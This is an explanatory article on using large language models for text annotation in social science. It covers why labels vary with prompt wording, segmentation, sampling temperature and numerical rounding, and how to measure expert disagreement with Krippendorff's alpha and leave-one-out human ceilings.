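# Prompt wording, text segmentation and expert disagreement in annotation by language models

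## Why a model's labels vary, and why experts are the yardstick

Text annotation means giving a text a label, a score or a ranking according to a codebook, a set of written rules that defines the labels and when each applies. Political scientists annotate speeches, linguists annotate sentences, and machine-learning researchers annotate examples for training and testing their systems. Annotators used to be subject experts, trained students, or crowd workers who do small paid tasks online. Researchers now often use large language models, programs that learn from very large collections of text to predict how a text continues. A model is fast and cheap, but it can label the same document differently when the researcher rewords the instructions, cuts the document into parts, or runs the model again without changing anything. Judging whether this variation is a defect requires knowing how much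 qualified people would disagree about the same document.

Some tasks leave little room for disagreement. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) includes a short codebook for scoring how specific a student's weekly study goal is. "Prepare for the tutorial" scores 0. Adding the day and "all the materials" raises the score to 1, and naming the five articles set for Friday's session raises it to 2. In a pilot, four annotators with PhD-level expertise reached agreement above 0.85, where 1 is perfect.

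Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?*, studied a much harder task, which was to read transcripts of two-hour interviews and name the three values that each person expressed most strongly. The interviewees were residents of China who talked about their hopes, anxieties and families. The list of values came from Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which sorts what people care about into ten types, such as security. Interviewees seldom name a value outright, so the annotator has to infer it from what they dwell on.

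A researcher who wants a model to do this must first choose a model and its instructions (the prompt), then decide whether to give it the whole transcript or segments of it, how to combine the segment labels into one answer, and how much randomness to allow in the output. A configuration is one complete set of these choices. Different configurations can produce different trios of values for the same interview.

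### How a model produces a label

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes in all the text so far, here the prompt and the transcript, and computes a score $z_i$, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Fang and colleagues suggest that social scientists think of next-token prediction as a greatly expanded logistic regression, with thousands of internally computed features instead of a handful of predictors and a whole vocabulary instead of two outcomes. The model picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation. It produces labels the same way, outputting "security" because that token was a likely continuation of the prompt and transcript. *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (Barrie,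 Palaiologou and Törnberg, 2026) points out that the model does not retrieve a fixed class for the document.

With only two possible labels, the probability of the first is $1/(1+e^{-(z_1-z_2)})$, which depends only on the gap between the two logits. If the gap is 4, the first label has a probability of 98.2%. A small disturbance that shrinks the gap by 0.2 lowers this to 97.8%, and the label stays the same. If the gap is 0.1, the same disturbance lowers the probability from 52.5% to 47.5%, and the label flips. A small disturbance is therefore far more likely to change the label of a borderline text, one for which the prompt leaves two labels about equally plausible, than that of a clear one.

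Many prompts also ask for an explanation before the label. Each word of the explanation becomes part of the model's input, so an early difference in phrasing can change the label.

### What changes from one labelling to the next

The most obvious source of variation is a changed input. Every token of the prompt enters the calculation, so a rewording can alter what counts as evidence or how strictly a criterion applies, even when a human reader would call the two versions equivalent. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) compared rewritten versions of one prompt about investors that kept the intended meaning. Restructuring the clauses moved the annotations by between 8 and 28 percentage points relative to the other phrasings, while swapping in synonyms moved them by about 3 points, too little to distinguish from chance. Segmentation changes the input more drastically.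 A model that receives only the last half hour of an interview cannot take account of a remark from the first ten minutes, and the rule chosen for combining the segments can also change the result. Such changes to the input can affect the labels of clear cases too, because they can alter the criterion itself.

Labels can also vary because of sampling. Many systems draw the next token at random, in proportion to its probability. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is by dividing every logit by a number $T$ before the softmax. If two labels have probabilities of 60% and 40% at $T=1$, repeated runs of an identical prompt will return the less likely label four times in ten. At $T=0.5$ the split becomes 69 to 31, and at zero the model should always return the likelier label. A low temperature makes labels more repeatable, but not necessarily more correct. In a temperature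 test on three models, *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) found that one, DeepSeek-V4 Pro Thinking, became modestly more accurate as the temperature rose from 0 to 1. At 1.5 both of its runs failed entirely. Failures at high temperatures came largely from output that was no longer valid JSON, the data format the software expected.

Some variation remains even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) reports a test in which the open-weight model Qwen3-235B received the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

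The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. For example, adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, but cancelling the two large numbers first gives 0.1. A server handles requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, affects how the software splits up its sums. When Thinking Machines Lab replaced the relevant routines with versions that always add in the same order, all 1,000 texts came out the same. The change slowed a test workload on a smaller model from 26 seconds to 42. Serving frameworks have begun to adopt such routines, according to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), but a researcher who reaches a model through a company's interface usually has no control over whether they are used.

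Rounding matters most for the same borderline texts. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran four small open models (8 to 12 billion parameters) 50 times per test prompt, varying the other prompts in the batch. The logits shifted by similar amounts everywhere, but the probabilities moved noticeably only when they lay between about 0.1 and 0.9, as the two-label arithmetic predicts. The prompts were exam questions, not annotation tasks, but the explanation rests on the softmax function and should carry over. The token probabilities from a single run may therefore already indicate which labels are fragile. Rounding is more likely to affect long outputs than short ones, because long outputs have more tokens that it could change. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that in reasoning models, which write out long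 intermediate steps, tiny differences in early tokens can lead to different chains of thought and different answers.

A further hazard resembles these three, but here the model itself changes. Companies may update a commercial model without notice, as Fang and colleagues warn, so last year's configuration may no longer exist even though the model's name is unchanged.

### Intra-coder and inter-coder reliability

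Content analysis, which turns texts into data by systematic coding, has long had terms for similar problems in human coders. Intra-coder reliability is how consistently one coder labels the same texts on a second occasion. Inter-coder reliability is how consistently different coders label the same texts when they work separately from the same codebook. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, Krippendorff calls these stability and replicability, and adds accuracy, the match with a trusted standard. Accuracy would be the strongest evidence, but trusted standards rarely exist, so Krippendorff prefers replicability. It is more demanding than stability because it falls when individual coders are inconsistent and also when coders disagree with each other.

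Coders whose agreement is being measured must not discuss the task with each other and must work only from the written instructions. If they discuss hard cases or settle them by consensus, agreement goes up, but an outsider can no longer tell from the figure whether the codebook alone would produce the same data again.

Barrie and colleagues apply this scheme to models. They repeat one prompt many times and treat each run as a coder, which measures the counterpart of intra-coder reliability. Differences between these runs are run-to-run variability. They also use several prompt variants with the same meaning and treat each variant as a coder, as a counterpart of inter-coder reliability. Differences among the labels that one model gives under different configurations are its intra-model variability. The prefix is "intra" because there is one model, although the human parallel is between coders.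 A good result on one measure does not guarantee a good result on the other. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) therefore first computes agreement among three runs of each task design, then compares the designs using the label that most runs gave.

The parallel is loose, and Barrie and colleagues call it partial. Human coders are different people working from the same codebook, whereas prompt variants give one model different instructions. Giving several models the same prompt would be closer to the human set-up. Agreement across prompt variants shows that one model's labels are robust to phrasing, which is a weaker finding than agreement between independent readers.

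People do not always repeat their own labels either. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), six annotators rescored some of the same images after five months. Their new scores had a correlation of 0.788 with their old ones, compared with 0.673 between different annotators in the dataset as a whole. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) reports a much lower figure for an interpretive task. One expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled the function of each, three times, with gaps of five weeks to ten months. The expert's labels agreed with their own earlier labels at a Cohen's kappa (another coefficient corrected for chance) of only 0.17 to 0.29. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max agreed with their own earlier labels at 0.50 to 0.85. The study tested only one expert, and the models' runs were almost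 back to back, so the gap is weak evidence about who is the better annotator. But it shows that a model can be more consistent than an expert on a task with no agreed right answer.

### Two views of human disagreement

When annotators disagree on a text's label, researchers usually take a majority vote. The winner becomes the gold label, which the study counts as correct, and researchers score models by how often they match it. On this view, disagreement is noise caused by carelessness, poor training or a vague codebook, and a better-run project would have less of it. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, accepts that this assumption works for questions such as whether an image contains a bird, but it works much less well for whether a comment is toxic. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026), who reviewed annotation research from seven leading conferences, call treating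 disagreement as technical noise a "consensus trap".

The rival view is that disagreement carries information about the text. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) asked people which relation a medical sentence expresses between two terms. One sentence said that patients given gadolinium agents "show signs of" a certain disease. Some annotators chose "cause" and others "side effect", and both readings are reasonable. Annotators all agreed on a sentence stating that antibiotics are the first-line treatment for typhus. The spread of answers thus separated the clear sentence from the unclear one, and a majority vote would have lost this information. Plank proposes the term "human label variation" for such differences, because "disagreement" suggests that somebody must be wrong.

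Content analysts had reached a similar position by a different route. In textbook passages that AcaWiki's *Content analysis* reproduces, Krippendorff denies that texts have "reader-independent" qualities or single meanings for readers to find. This is consistent with his concern for agreement, because agreement shows that a codebook communicates well enough for separate readers to apply it in the same way, not that they have uncovered a fact inside the text.

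A stricter codebook could often remove the disagreement, but it would make the labels worse. Aroyo and Welty cite guidelines that required annotators to treat geographic relations as static, so they had to mark Monica Lewinsky as located in Washington in a sentence about her leaving it. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, make the general point that counting a keyword is perfectly replicable but usually misses the concept the researcher cares about.

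A weakness of the second view is that people make mistakes, so a split vote is evidence of ambiguity but not proof of it. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators explained their labels for 500 items and then judged their own and each other's explanations. Errors were frequent among labels that had looked like legitimate variation. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a statistical model that divides variation into parts, including item difficulty, annotator bias and momentary noise, and tests whether a single shared truth fits a given task.

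### Expert disagreement as the comparison

For interpretive tasks, the second view is hard to avoid. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), two annotators had definitions and examples to work from, but they chose the same main Schwartz value for only 62.4% of 1,000 short Russian texts. A two-hour interview leaves far more room for different readings, and the six experts in the study by Kostina and colleagues reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.389, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

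Because experts disagree, perfect agreement with the gold labels is the wrong standard for a model. If six experts split four to two on whether an interview expresses a value, the majority supplies the gold label, and only four of the six, or 67%, match it. A model that scores 67% on such interviews does as well as the average expert. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* suggests that accuracy against gold labels is better understood as agreement between annotators.

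A model's stability should also be judged against how far experts agree. Suppose all six experts find security in one interview but divide three to three over tradition in another. If the model's answer on security changes with each rewording of the prompt, the model has a problem, since nothing in the interview seems to explain the changes. If its answer on tradition changes, the interview may be the reason. A model that reports tradition under every prompt would score perfectly on a test of stability alone, but its labels would not reflect the experts' disagreement.

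Some evidence suggests that models and people have trouble with the same texts. Nakamura and colleagues repeated yes-or-no classification tasks from 14 political science studies with 13 models, 165 crowd workers and the three PhD students who wrote the paper. The models disagreed with one another more on the texts that divided the students. Clarifying a vague codebook raised agreement among the students and between students and models, so the rules had caused part of the disagreement. The students were not specialists in all 14 subjects, and answering a yes-or-no question is very different from ranking values in an interview, but the result is consistent with ambiguity causing disagreement among both people and models.

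Crowd workers are cheaper than experts, but their disagreement mixes ambiguity with inattention, and in the same study they agreed with the students substantially less than the models did. Expertise is not always an advantage. Aroyo and Welty found that medical experts marked relations that a sentence did not express, because they knew the relations to be true, while crowd workers kept closer to the words. The case for experts is strongest when applying the codebook takes knowledge that most people lack, such as identifying Schwartz's values in a conversation about family and money.

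A model could match the experts' overall level of disagreement by coincidence. Experts differ because they bring different training and experience to a text, whereas a model's label may change because of a reordered clause or a busy server. Kostina and colleagues therefore also check whether the model's labels vary on the same values that divide the experts. If they do, the model may be responding to real ambiguity in the interview. If they vary on other values, the cause is more likely to be the model itself.

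## Measuring how far the experts disagree

To check whether a model's labels vary on the same texts that divide the experts, a researcher needs each expert's own labels, but many published datasets contain only one label per text. Nakamura and colleagues had this problem when they compared their coders with the original annotators of three of the political science datasets. They could see whether their coders departed from the original labels, but not how much the original annotators had disagreed. They had to recruit new experts to measure how far experts disagree.

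### Collecting the labels

Several experts should label the same texts, preferably a random sample of the corpus, without seeing one another's answers. The researcher should store each label with the expert's identity before the experts discuss their answers. Measuring disagreement requires at least two experts, but two can only agree or disagree on a text. With six, the researcher can distinguish a five-to-one split from an even one.

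The experts also need the same codebook that the model will get. In *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (Chang, Ang and Sun, 2026), annotators trained in policy analysis read pairs of Chinese government directives and judged whether the later one continued, broadened, narrowed or reversed the earlier one, or belonged to a different policy domain. They were originally told to mark a pair as unrelated only if the subjects clearly differed, but a later codebook counted a pair as related only if both directives governed the same programme. Two coders who labelled 119 pairs under the later codebook agreed on relatedness 88% of the time, but each matched the original labels only 43 to 45% of the time. A model that followed the later codebook perfectly would therefore have scored poorly against the original labels.

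Training and reconciliation cause a less visible mismatch between coders and model. In training, coders practise on example texts before the real labelling, usually with feedback. In reconciliation, they discuss their disagreements and settle on a joint label. Both tend to raise agreement, but coders also pick up unwritten rules that a model given only the codebook does not receive. Reconciliation also erases the disagreement that the study is meant to measure, unless the researcher keeps the earlier labels.

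Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2024), in *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?*, give some idea of how much this unwritten knowledge matters. In SILICON, their workflow for annotation in management research, three research assistants label a sample, discuss their disagreements and relabel it until their agreement passes a threshold. They repeat this with fresh samples until they pass on the first attempt, and then write up the codebook. Cheng and colleagues compared these assistants with three others who received the finished codebook but had not helped to develop it. They call the first group experts and the second crowd workers. Across six tasks, agreement (mean Cohen's kappa) was 0.1 to 0.4 higher among the experts. For classifying what customers intended in service dialogues, it was 0.61 among the experts and 0.23 among the crowd workers.

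Both groups were research assistants, and the "experts" were undergraduates, so the comparison shows little about subject expertise or about paid crowd workers. The main difference was that only the insiders had taken part in the discussions. On the dialogue task, most of the models agreed better with the outsiders. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the models and the outsiders made the same mistakes, but both also had only the written codebook to work from.

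Even months of discussion between experts may leave a codebook incomplete. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes two experts who met weekly for six months to label transcripts of tutoring sessions, discuss disagreements and revise their codebook. When a panel of models applied the final version, its combined labels matched the experts' consensus labels only 57.8% of the time. The researchers also had experts label a selection of disputed cases and explain their reasoning, then had a model use these responses to revise the earliest codebook. With that revision, the panel matched the consensus labels 64.9% of the time. Perhaps the experts had settled some distinctions in conversation without adding them to their own codebook.

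At the other extreme, Nakamura and colleagues gave their three coders no training, pilot round or reconciliation, because any of these could have given the coders information that the models lacked. As they acknowledge, the resulting benchmark probably understates what a trained team would achieve. A compromise is to put the training in writing. Chang and colleagues gave new coders a guide, 90 example pairs with labels and written reasons, and a blind test of 30 further pairs, on which agreement between two coders reached a kappa of 0.519. A researcher could also give the guide and examples to the model, then compare the model and the experts on texts that neither has seen.

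### Krippendorff's alpha

The simplest measure of agreement is raw agreement, the share of pairs of experts who gave a text the same label. Its weakness is that some agreement would occur by chance. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by comparing the observed disagreement, $D_o$, with the disagreement to expect if someone shuffled all the labels and dealt them out to the texts at random, $D_e$:

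$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Suppose four experts decide whether each of ten documents expresses a certain value, and the documents receive 4, 4, 3, 0, 0, 1, 1, 3, 2 and 1 positive votes. Four experts form six pairs, so there are 60 pairs of labels across the ten documents. A unanimous document has no disagreeing pairs, a three-to-one split has three, and an even split has four. Five documents split three to one and one splits evenly, which makes 5 × 3 + 4 = 19 disagreeing pairs:

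$$D_o = \frac{19}{60} \approx 0.317$$

For the expected disagreement, put all 40 labels in one pile, 19 positive and 21 negative. The pile contains 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 possible pairs, and 19 × 21 = 399 of them consist of one positive and one negative label:

$$D_e = \frac{399}{780} \approx 0.512$$

Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.317/0.512, or about 0.38. Raw agreement is 68%, but the experts still disagreed 62% as often as they would have if their labels had been shuffled.

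Ten documents are too few to estimate alpha precisely. Dropping the evenly split document raises alpha to 0.46, and dropping one of the unanimously positive documents lowers it to 0.30. A study with a small sample should report a confidence interval.

The same formula works with more than two labels, any number of experts and data with gaps. For ordered scores, it can count a large disagreement as worse than a small one. Fang and colleagues use the R function `kripp.alpha` from the package `irr`. The function takes a table with one row per coder and one column per text. They set its method to "interval" for their specificity scores, so that 0 against 2 counts as a bigger disagreement than 0 against 1. For unordered labels, such as types of value, the right setting is "nominal". Cohen's kappa applies a similar correction to two coders at a time.

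*Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) uses Krippendorff's conventional cut-offs for alpha, which treat data as reliable from 0.80, tentative from 0.67 to 0.79, and unreliable below that. These cut-offs suit a researcher who wants one trustworthy label per text. They are less useful for deciding whether a model can be judged against experts, since alpha may be low because the task is hard.

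### Rare labels

Alpha can be low even when the experts nearly always agree. For example, two coders might label the same 100 texts and disagree on eight. The table shows alpha in this case when the positive label is rare and when it is common.

| | Positive label rare | Positive label common |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders say yes | 2 | 46 |
| Both coders say no | 90 | 46 |
| Coders split | 8 | 8 |
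| Raw agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Expected disagreement | 0.113 | 0.503 |
| Alpha | 0.29 | 0.84 |

When almost every label is "no", shuffled labels would also agree most of the time, so eight splits amount to most of the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is also more sensitive to a single label in the rare case. If one coder changes a "no" to "yes" on one of the split texts, alpha rises from 0.29 to 0.43, compared with a rise from 0.84 to 0.86 in the common case.

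The low figure reflects a real problem and is not just a statistical quirk. At least one of the coders said yes to ten texts, and they agreed on only two of those. They have shown that they can recognise when the concept is absent, but not that they can find it when it is present. Chang and colleagues also report Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that is less sensitive to lopsided labels. For the rare case above, AC1 is about 0.91, which would hide the problem. It is safest to report alpha, raw agreement and the share of positive labels together. Adding more texts that are likely to be positive makes alpha steadier, but alpha then describes the enriched sample rather than the corpus.

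Measured agreement on rating scales can also be low when all the scores bunch together, even if the raters nearly agree. In *Computational Phenomenology of Borderline Personality Disorder* (2025), raters judged the validity of analyses written by people and models. Their alpha for the human analysis was only 0.55 because they varied between scores of 4 and 5, although about 86% of the scores were within one point of each other.

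### The human ceiling

Alpha measures agreement across the whole group of experts. To judge a model, it also helps to know how well a single expert would do if scored against other people's labels, as the model is. This score is called the human ceiling. To calculate it, the researcher leaves out one expert, combines the labels of the rest, usually by majority vote, and scores that expert against the result. The researcher repeats this for every expert and averages the scores. Kostina and colleagues calculate a human ceiling this way for their six experts.

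In the ten-document example, every expert matches the other three on the four unanimous documents, so each of those scores 100%. On each of the five documents that split three to one, the three experts in the majority match and the fourth does not, for a score of 75%. The evenly split document scores 0%, because removing any expert leaves a two-to-one majority for the opposite label. The average over the ten documents is 77.5%.

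Each expert's own vote should be left out of the majority they are scored against, because otherwise they would partly be agreeing with themselves. With their own votes included and ties settled by a coin toss, the same experts would score 82.5%. The model should be scored against the same references, here the majorities of three experts. Combined labels are easier to match than individual ones. In the study by Nakamura and colleagues, models' average alpha was 0.08 higher against the coders' majority label than against individual coders. Comparing a model's agreement with the majority to the agreement between pairs of experts therefore overstates the model's performance relative to the experts'.

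The word "ceiling" is slightly misleading, since a model can score above it. In this example, a model that always gave the majority label, and either label for the tied document, would score 95%. It would predict the group's labels better than the average expert does, though it would not necessarily be better at reading the documents.

With only two coders, leaving one out leaves a single label to compare with, so the agreement between the two serves as the ceiling. This ceiling is only informative if the coders and the model are tested on the same texts, with the same reference labels and under the same rules. Chang and colleagues use their coders' kappa of 0.527 as the ceiling, and report that a small open model which they trained further on expert labels reached 0.524. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the coders' kappa comes from 119 pairs labelled under the final codebook,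 while the model's comes from 1,000 pairs, some of whose reference labels were made under an earlier, looser rule.

### Fourteen political science tasks

The study by Nakamura and colleagues shows how much human agreement varies from task to task. They took 13 articles from three leading political science journals, added a fourteenth on an unusually elusive concept (the framing of climate change as a security threat), and drew 100 random texts from each study's corpus. Most of the articles had no published codebook, so the researchers had GPT-5.5 draft one from each article and corrected it against the text. Three PhD students then answered a yes-or-no question about every text. Six of the fourteen tasks show the range:

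| Concept | Alpha | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Negative campaigning | 0.87 | 98.7% |
| Fiscal policy | 0.73 | 88.0% |
| Climate security | 0.43 | 87.3% |
| Commercial issues in diplomacy | 0.37 | 90.0% |
| An adversary's domestic politics | 0.27 | 64.0% |
| Emotive rhetoric | −0.02 | 53.3% |

Only one of the fourteen tasks reached the conventional alpha threshold of 0.80, and eleven fell below 0.67. The rare-label problem explains part of this. The students agreed slightly more often on commercial issues than on fiscal policy, but alpha was half as high for commercial issues. That was one of four tasks in which fewer than 14% of the labels were positive, and all four had raw agreement above 85% but an alpha below 0.45. Alpha can still be high when a label is rare. It was 0.87 for negative campaigning, where raw agreement and alpha together imply that one of the labels made up only about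 a twentieth of the total.

To test whether the students' low agreement reflected a lack of specialist knowledge, Nakamura and colleagues recruited five political scientists with doctorates and relevant expertise, two for climate security and three for fiscal policy. For each task, the experts used the same codebooks as the students to label the ten texts on which a panel of ten models agreed most and the ten on which it agreed least. The experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on the texts where the models agreed most. On the texts where the models agreed least, expert agreement fell to 60%, not far above the 50% that coin tosses would give. The students' agreement also fell from 93% to 60%.

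The test was small, with five experts and 40 texts, and the texts came from the two extremes, so the 60% applies to the hardest cases and not to a typical sample. Still, it is evidence that specialists would not have found the disputed texts easy. The students also agreed with one another about as much as the original coders did. On sentences from British party manifestos, using the original researchers' codebook, the students' average pairwise alpha was 0.51, against 0.45 among the six original coders. On a task about nostalgia in manifestos, the figures were 0.55 and 0.56.

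### When the codebook is at fault

The codebook asked for emotionally charged words that evoke feelings, but gave no rule for routine parliamentary courtesies. One of the disputed texts is a minister's reply that thanks a colleague for running "such an effective campaign". Coders who must invent their own rule for such cases will disagree however carefully they read, so the near-zero alpha for emotive rhetoric does not mean that parliamentary speeches are too unclear to code.

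Nakamura and colleagues tested how much a better codebook helps in deciding whether advice to American leaders during Cold War crises concerned an adversary's politics or military matters. With a revised codebook, alpha among the three students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. The researchers describe the revision as adding clearer definitions, more explicit rules and guidance for mixed cases, but the two versions printed in their appendix contain almost the same rules. The main addition is four sample passages, two military and two political, so a few well-chosen examples may have made a large difference. Agreement between the students and most of the recent models also rose, but two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the longer codebook.

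The students, who also wrote the study, had already labelled these texts once, so practice or shared expectations may account for some of the gain. An experiment with crowd workers avoids the practice problem. The researchers randomly assigned 10 workers to the original codebook and 12 to the revised one, for the same 20 texts. Alpha within the groups was 0.05 with the original and 0.36 with the revision. The workers' agreement with the students rose only from 60% to 66%, which could be chance. So there is much better evidence that the revision made the workers more consistent with one another than that it brought them closer to the students' reading.

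SILICON offers further, though qualified, support. Cheng and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a model that is now well out of date, either a codebook adapted from earlier research in a single step or one that their assistants had refined over several rounds. The refined codebook raised the model's kappa with the assistants' majority labels by 0.1 to 0.5 across six tasks. Part of this gain came from the study's design, because the assistants had made those labels under the refined codebook, so a model using the other one was answering a somewhat different question.

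A low expert alpha may therefore come from the texts, the codebook or the annotators, and a single round of labelling cannot separate these causes. Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, found signs of all three when 24 linguistics students labelled evaluative language in TED talks. Alpha for individual categories ranged from −0.04 to 0.54, depending on the category and the subject of the talk. Some students missed obvious evaluations, which the researchers attributed to fatigue, weak English or lack of interest. The codebook also did not specify whether to label the explicit or the implied meaning of a sentence, and even students with excellent English disagreed over that. Other sentences had both meanings, and either label was defensible.

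A practical way to test whether the codebook is causing disagreement is to revise it where the experts split and then measure again, ideally with new coders and new texts. If alpha rises, the old codebook was part of the problem. If alpha hardly changes and the coders are attentive, the texts are the more likely explanation. Chang and colleagues' two coders had trouble with degrees of policy change even with the final codebook and its worked examples. Both chose continuation, broadening or narrowing in 20 cases, but they chose the same one in only seven. Reversals were easier to code because a directive that repeals another usually cites it.

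Kostina and colleagues take the low alpha among their six experts as a sign that the task is inherently ambiguous. They may well be right, but the figure comes from one round of labelling, and the instructions for deciding which values are most prominent may have caused some of the disagreement.

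## Changing the wording of the prompt

Rewriting a prompt can change how it describes a task or change the task itself. "Decide whether the speaker attacks another party" and "Determine if the speaker is attacking another party" call for the same judgement, so a model should give each speech the same label under both. If the labels differ, they are unstable. Adding "Sarcasm counts as an attack" changes the codebook, so if the model then finds more attacks, it may just be following the new rule.

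Studies of "prompt sensitivity" often include both types of change. The table lists common examples and shows which ones leave the task the same.

| Change | Example | Same task? |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | "Determine" for "decide" | Yes |
| Clause order | The question comes before the role instead of after it | Yes |
| Label order | "No or yes" for "yes or no" | Yes, unless the order has a meaning |
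| Typos, spacing, punctuation | A missing comma | Yes, if the sense survives |
| Definitions and classification rules | "Sarcasm counts as an attack" | No |
| Label set | A new label, "unclear" | No |
| Background on the author | The speaker's party | Usually not |
| Request for reasoning | An explanation with each label | Same codebook, different procedure |

Rewording a prompt tests stability only if the task stays the same. It then shows whether another researcher who wrote a different prompt from the same codebook would get the same labels. A new definition, rule or label set changes the task and so produces a different measurement. Comparing the new measurement with the old one can help a researcher decide which captures the concept better, but a difference between them is not evidence of instability.

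Adding background information to a prompt is a borderline case of rewording, because it keeps the codebook's rules but gives the annotator new information. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* asked which of two business models was more likely to succeed and added a sentence naming a backer. Naming the investor Peter Thiel or the entrepreneur Elon Musk moved the answers by about 13 percentage points compared with an unknown name. Asking for an explanation is also a borderline case. If only one of two human coders had to justify every decision in writing, a careful team would treat their work as two procedures, even with a shared codebook.

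### Building the variants

The most direct method is to write the variants by hand. Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, wrote 20 versions of the prompt for each of two tasks, half of them formal and half conversational, and kept the labels and formatting fixed. This gives close control over the wording, but all the prompts reflect one person's habits, and Liu expects prompts by several researchers to vary more. A team could ask colleagues to each write a prompt from the same codebook without seeing one another's. The prompts would then differ as they do when researchers work independently, which is the variation a stability test is meant to assess.

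Having a model paraphrase the prompt is quicker than having people do it. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 12 versions of their prompts in *Flaw or Artifact?*. A researcher who uses every paraphrase the model produces cannot favour convenient phrasings, but models tend to write regular, standard prose. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Brittlebench* that this may make paraphrased questions easier for other models to answer. Automatic variants could then make a model look more stable than it would if different people had written the prompts.

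A paraphrase can also change a rule without anyone noticing. If "mainly about the economy" becomes "about the economy", more texts will qualify. Someone who knows the codebook should therefore compare each variant with the original and check whether any text could deserve a different label under the two versions. The researcher should discard faulty variants before looking at the model's labels, because afterwards it is tempting to find fault with the variants that gave awkward results.

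Even hand-written variants need this check. One variant in the business-model study asked for the viewpoint of "an investor in it" instead of "an investor in this startup". On its own, the new sentence doesn't make clear what "it" refers to, and a human reader might hesitate too.

A third method is to switch components of the prompt on and off. In *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways*, Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2024) varied four features with two settings each, which gives 16 prompts. Eight of these include definitions and eight do not, and the other three features are balanced across the two groups. The difference between the groups' average results is therefore the average effect of adding definitions. Most such components alter the task, so this design mainly shows which parts of a prompt matter and is less useful as a test of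 stability. An average can also hide cases where a component helps in one prompt and harms in another.

Whatever the method, a difference between two single runs may be run-to-run variability, so each prompt needs several runs, as in *Prompt Stability Scoring*.

### How far rewording moves the labels

The business-model study shows how large the effect can be on a single item. Its two descriptions were of an online shop selling eco-friendly children's clothes and a sustainable clothing brand for millennials. Commercial models of August 2025 had to answer with one letter, A or B, and the researchers used the probabilities behind the letter to measure small shifts. They compared five versions of the question, with 20 runs of each:

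- the original, which asked "which business model is more likely to succeed"
- a version with pronouns ("which one")
- a version with a synonym ("more probable to succeed")
- a version with a noun in place of the adjective ("has the greater likelihood of success")
- a version that moved the investor's viewpoint from the start of the sentence to the end.

Moving the viewpoint clause shifted the answers by up to 28 points, while using a synonym made almost no difference. The version with the noun differed from the original by 16.5 points. For comparison, the researchers also changed the question itself, from which model would succeed to which was better written. This shifted the answers by about 13 points, less than the largest effect of moving the clause.

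Some of these differences could be noise. When the researchers sent GPT-4o the original prompt 100 times, the probability of choosing A ranged from 68% to 92%, so two single runs could differ by 24 points without any rewording. Averages over 20 runs vary much less, and chance can't easily explain the larger gaps. The greater weakness is that every run used the same two descriptions. A 28-point drop from 60% would change the more likely label, but the same drop from 90% would not, so we can't tell from this study how many labels would change across a corpus.

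Liu's study used many more texts. In one task, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B, two small models now well out of date, sorted 500 questions at temperature zero by the type of answer they called for, such as a person, a number or a location. Depending on the prompt, GPT-4o mini matched 54.6% to 80.8% of the dataset's reference labels, and Llama matched 39.2% to 75.6%. GPT-4o mini did best when told to "examine the meaning of the question and identify the type of answer", and worst when asked what kind of answer someone posing the question would expect. Both prompts listed the same six labels.

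Formal prompts gave GPT-4o mini an average accuracy of 73.7%, against 69.9% for conversational ones, but the best and worst formal prompts still differed by 18 points, so writing more formally would not have solved the problem. The prompts Liu quotes list the labels without defining them, and the difference between "entity" and "description" is not obvious. Without definitions, a model may depend more on incidental wording. Adding them might have reduced this variation, but the experiment did not test this.

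In Liu's other task, the models rated the truth of 1,200 statements on a six-point scale, and Liu compared their ratings with those of the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Rewording the prompt hardly changed the scores. GPT-4o mini's average closeness to PolitiFact's ratings, where 1 is a perfect match, stayed between 0.755 and 0.770. Liu concludes that knowledge stored in the model anchors its answers and makes them less sensitive to phrasing.

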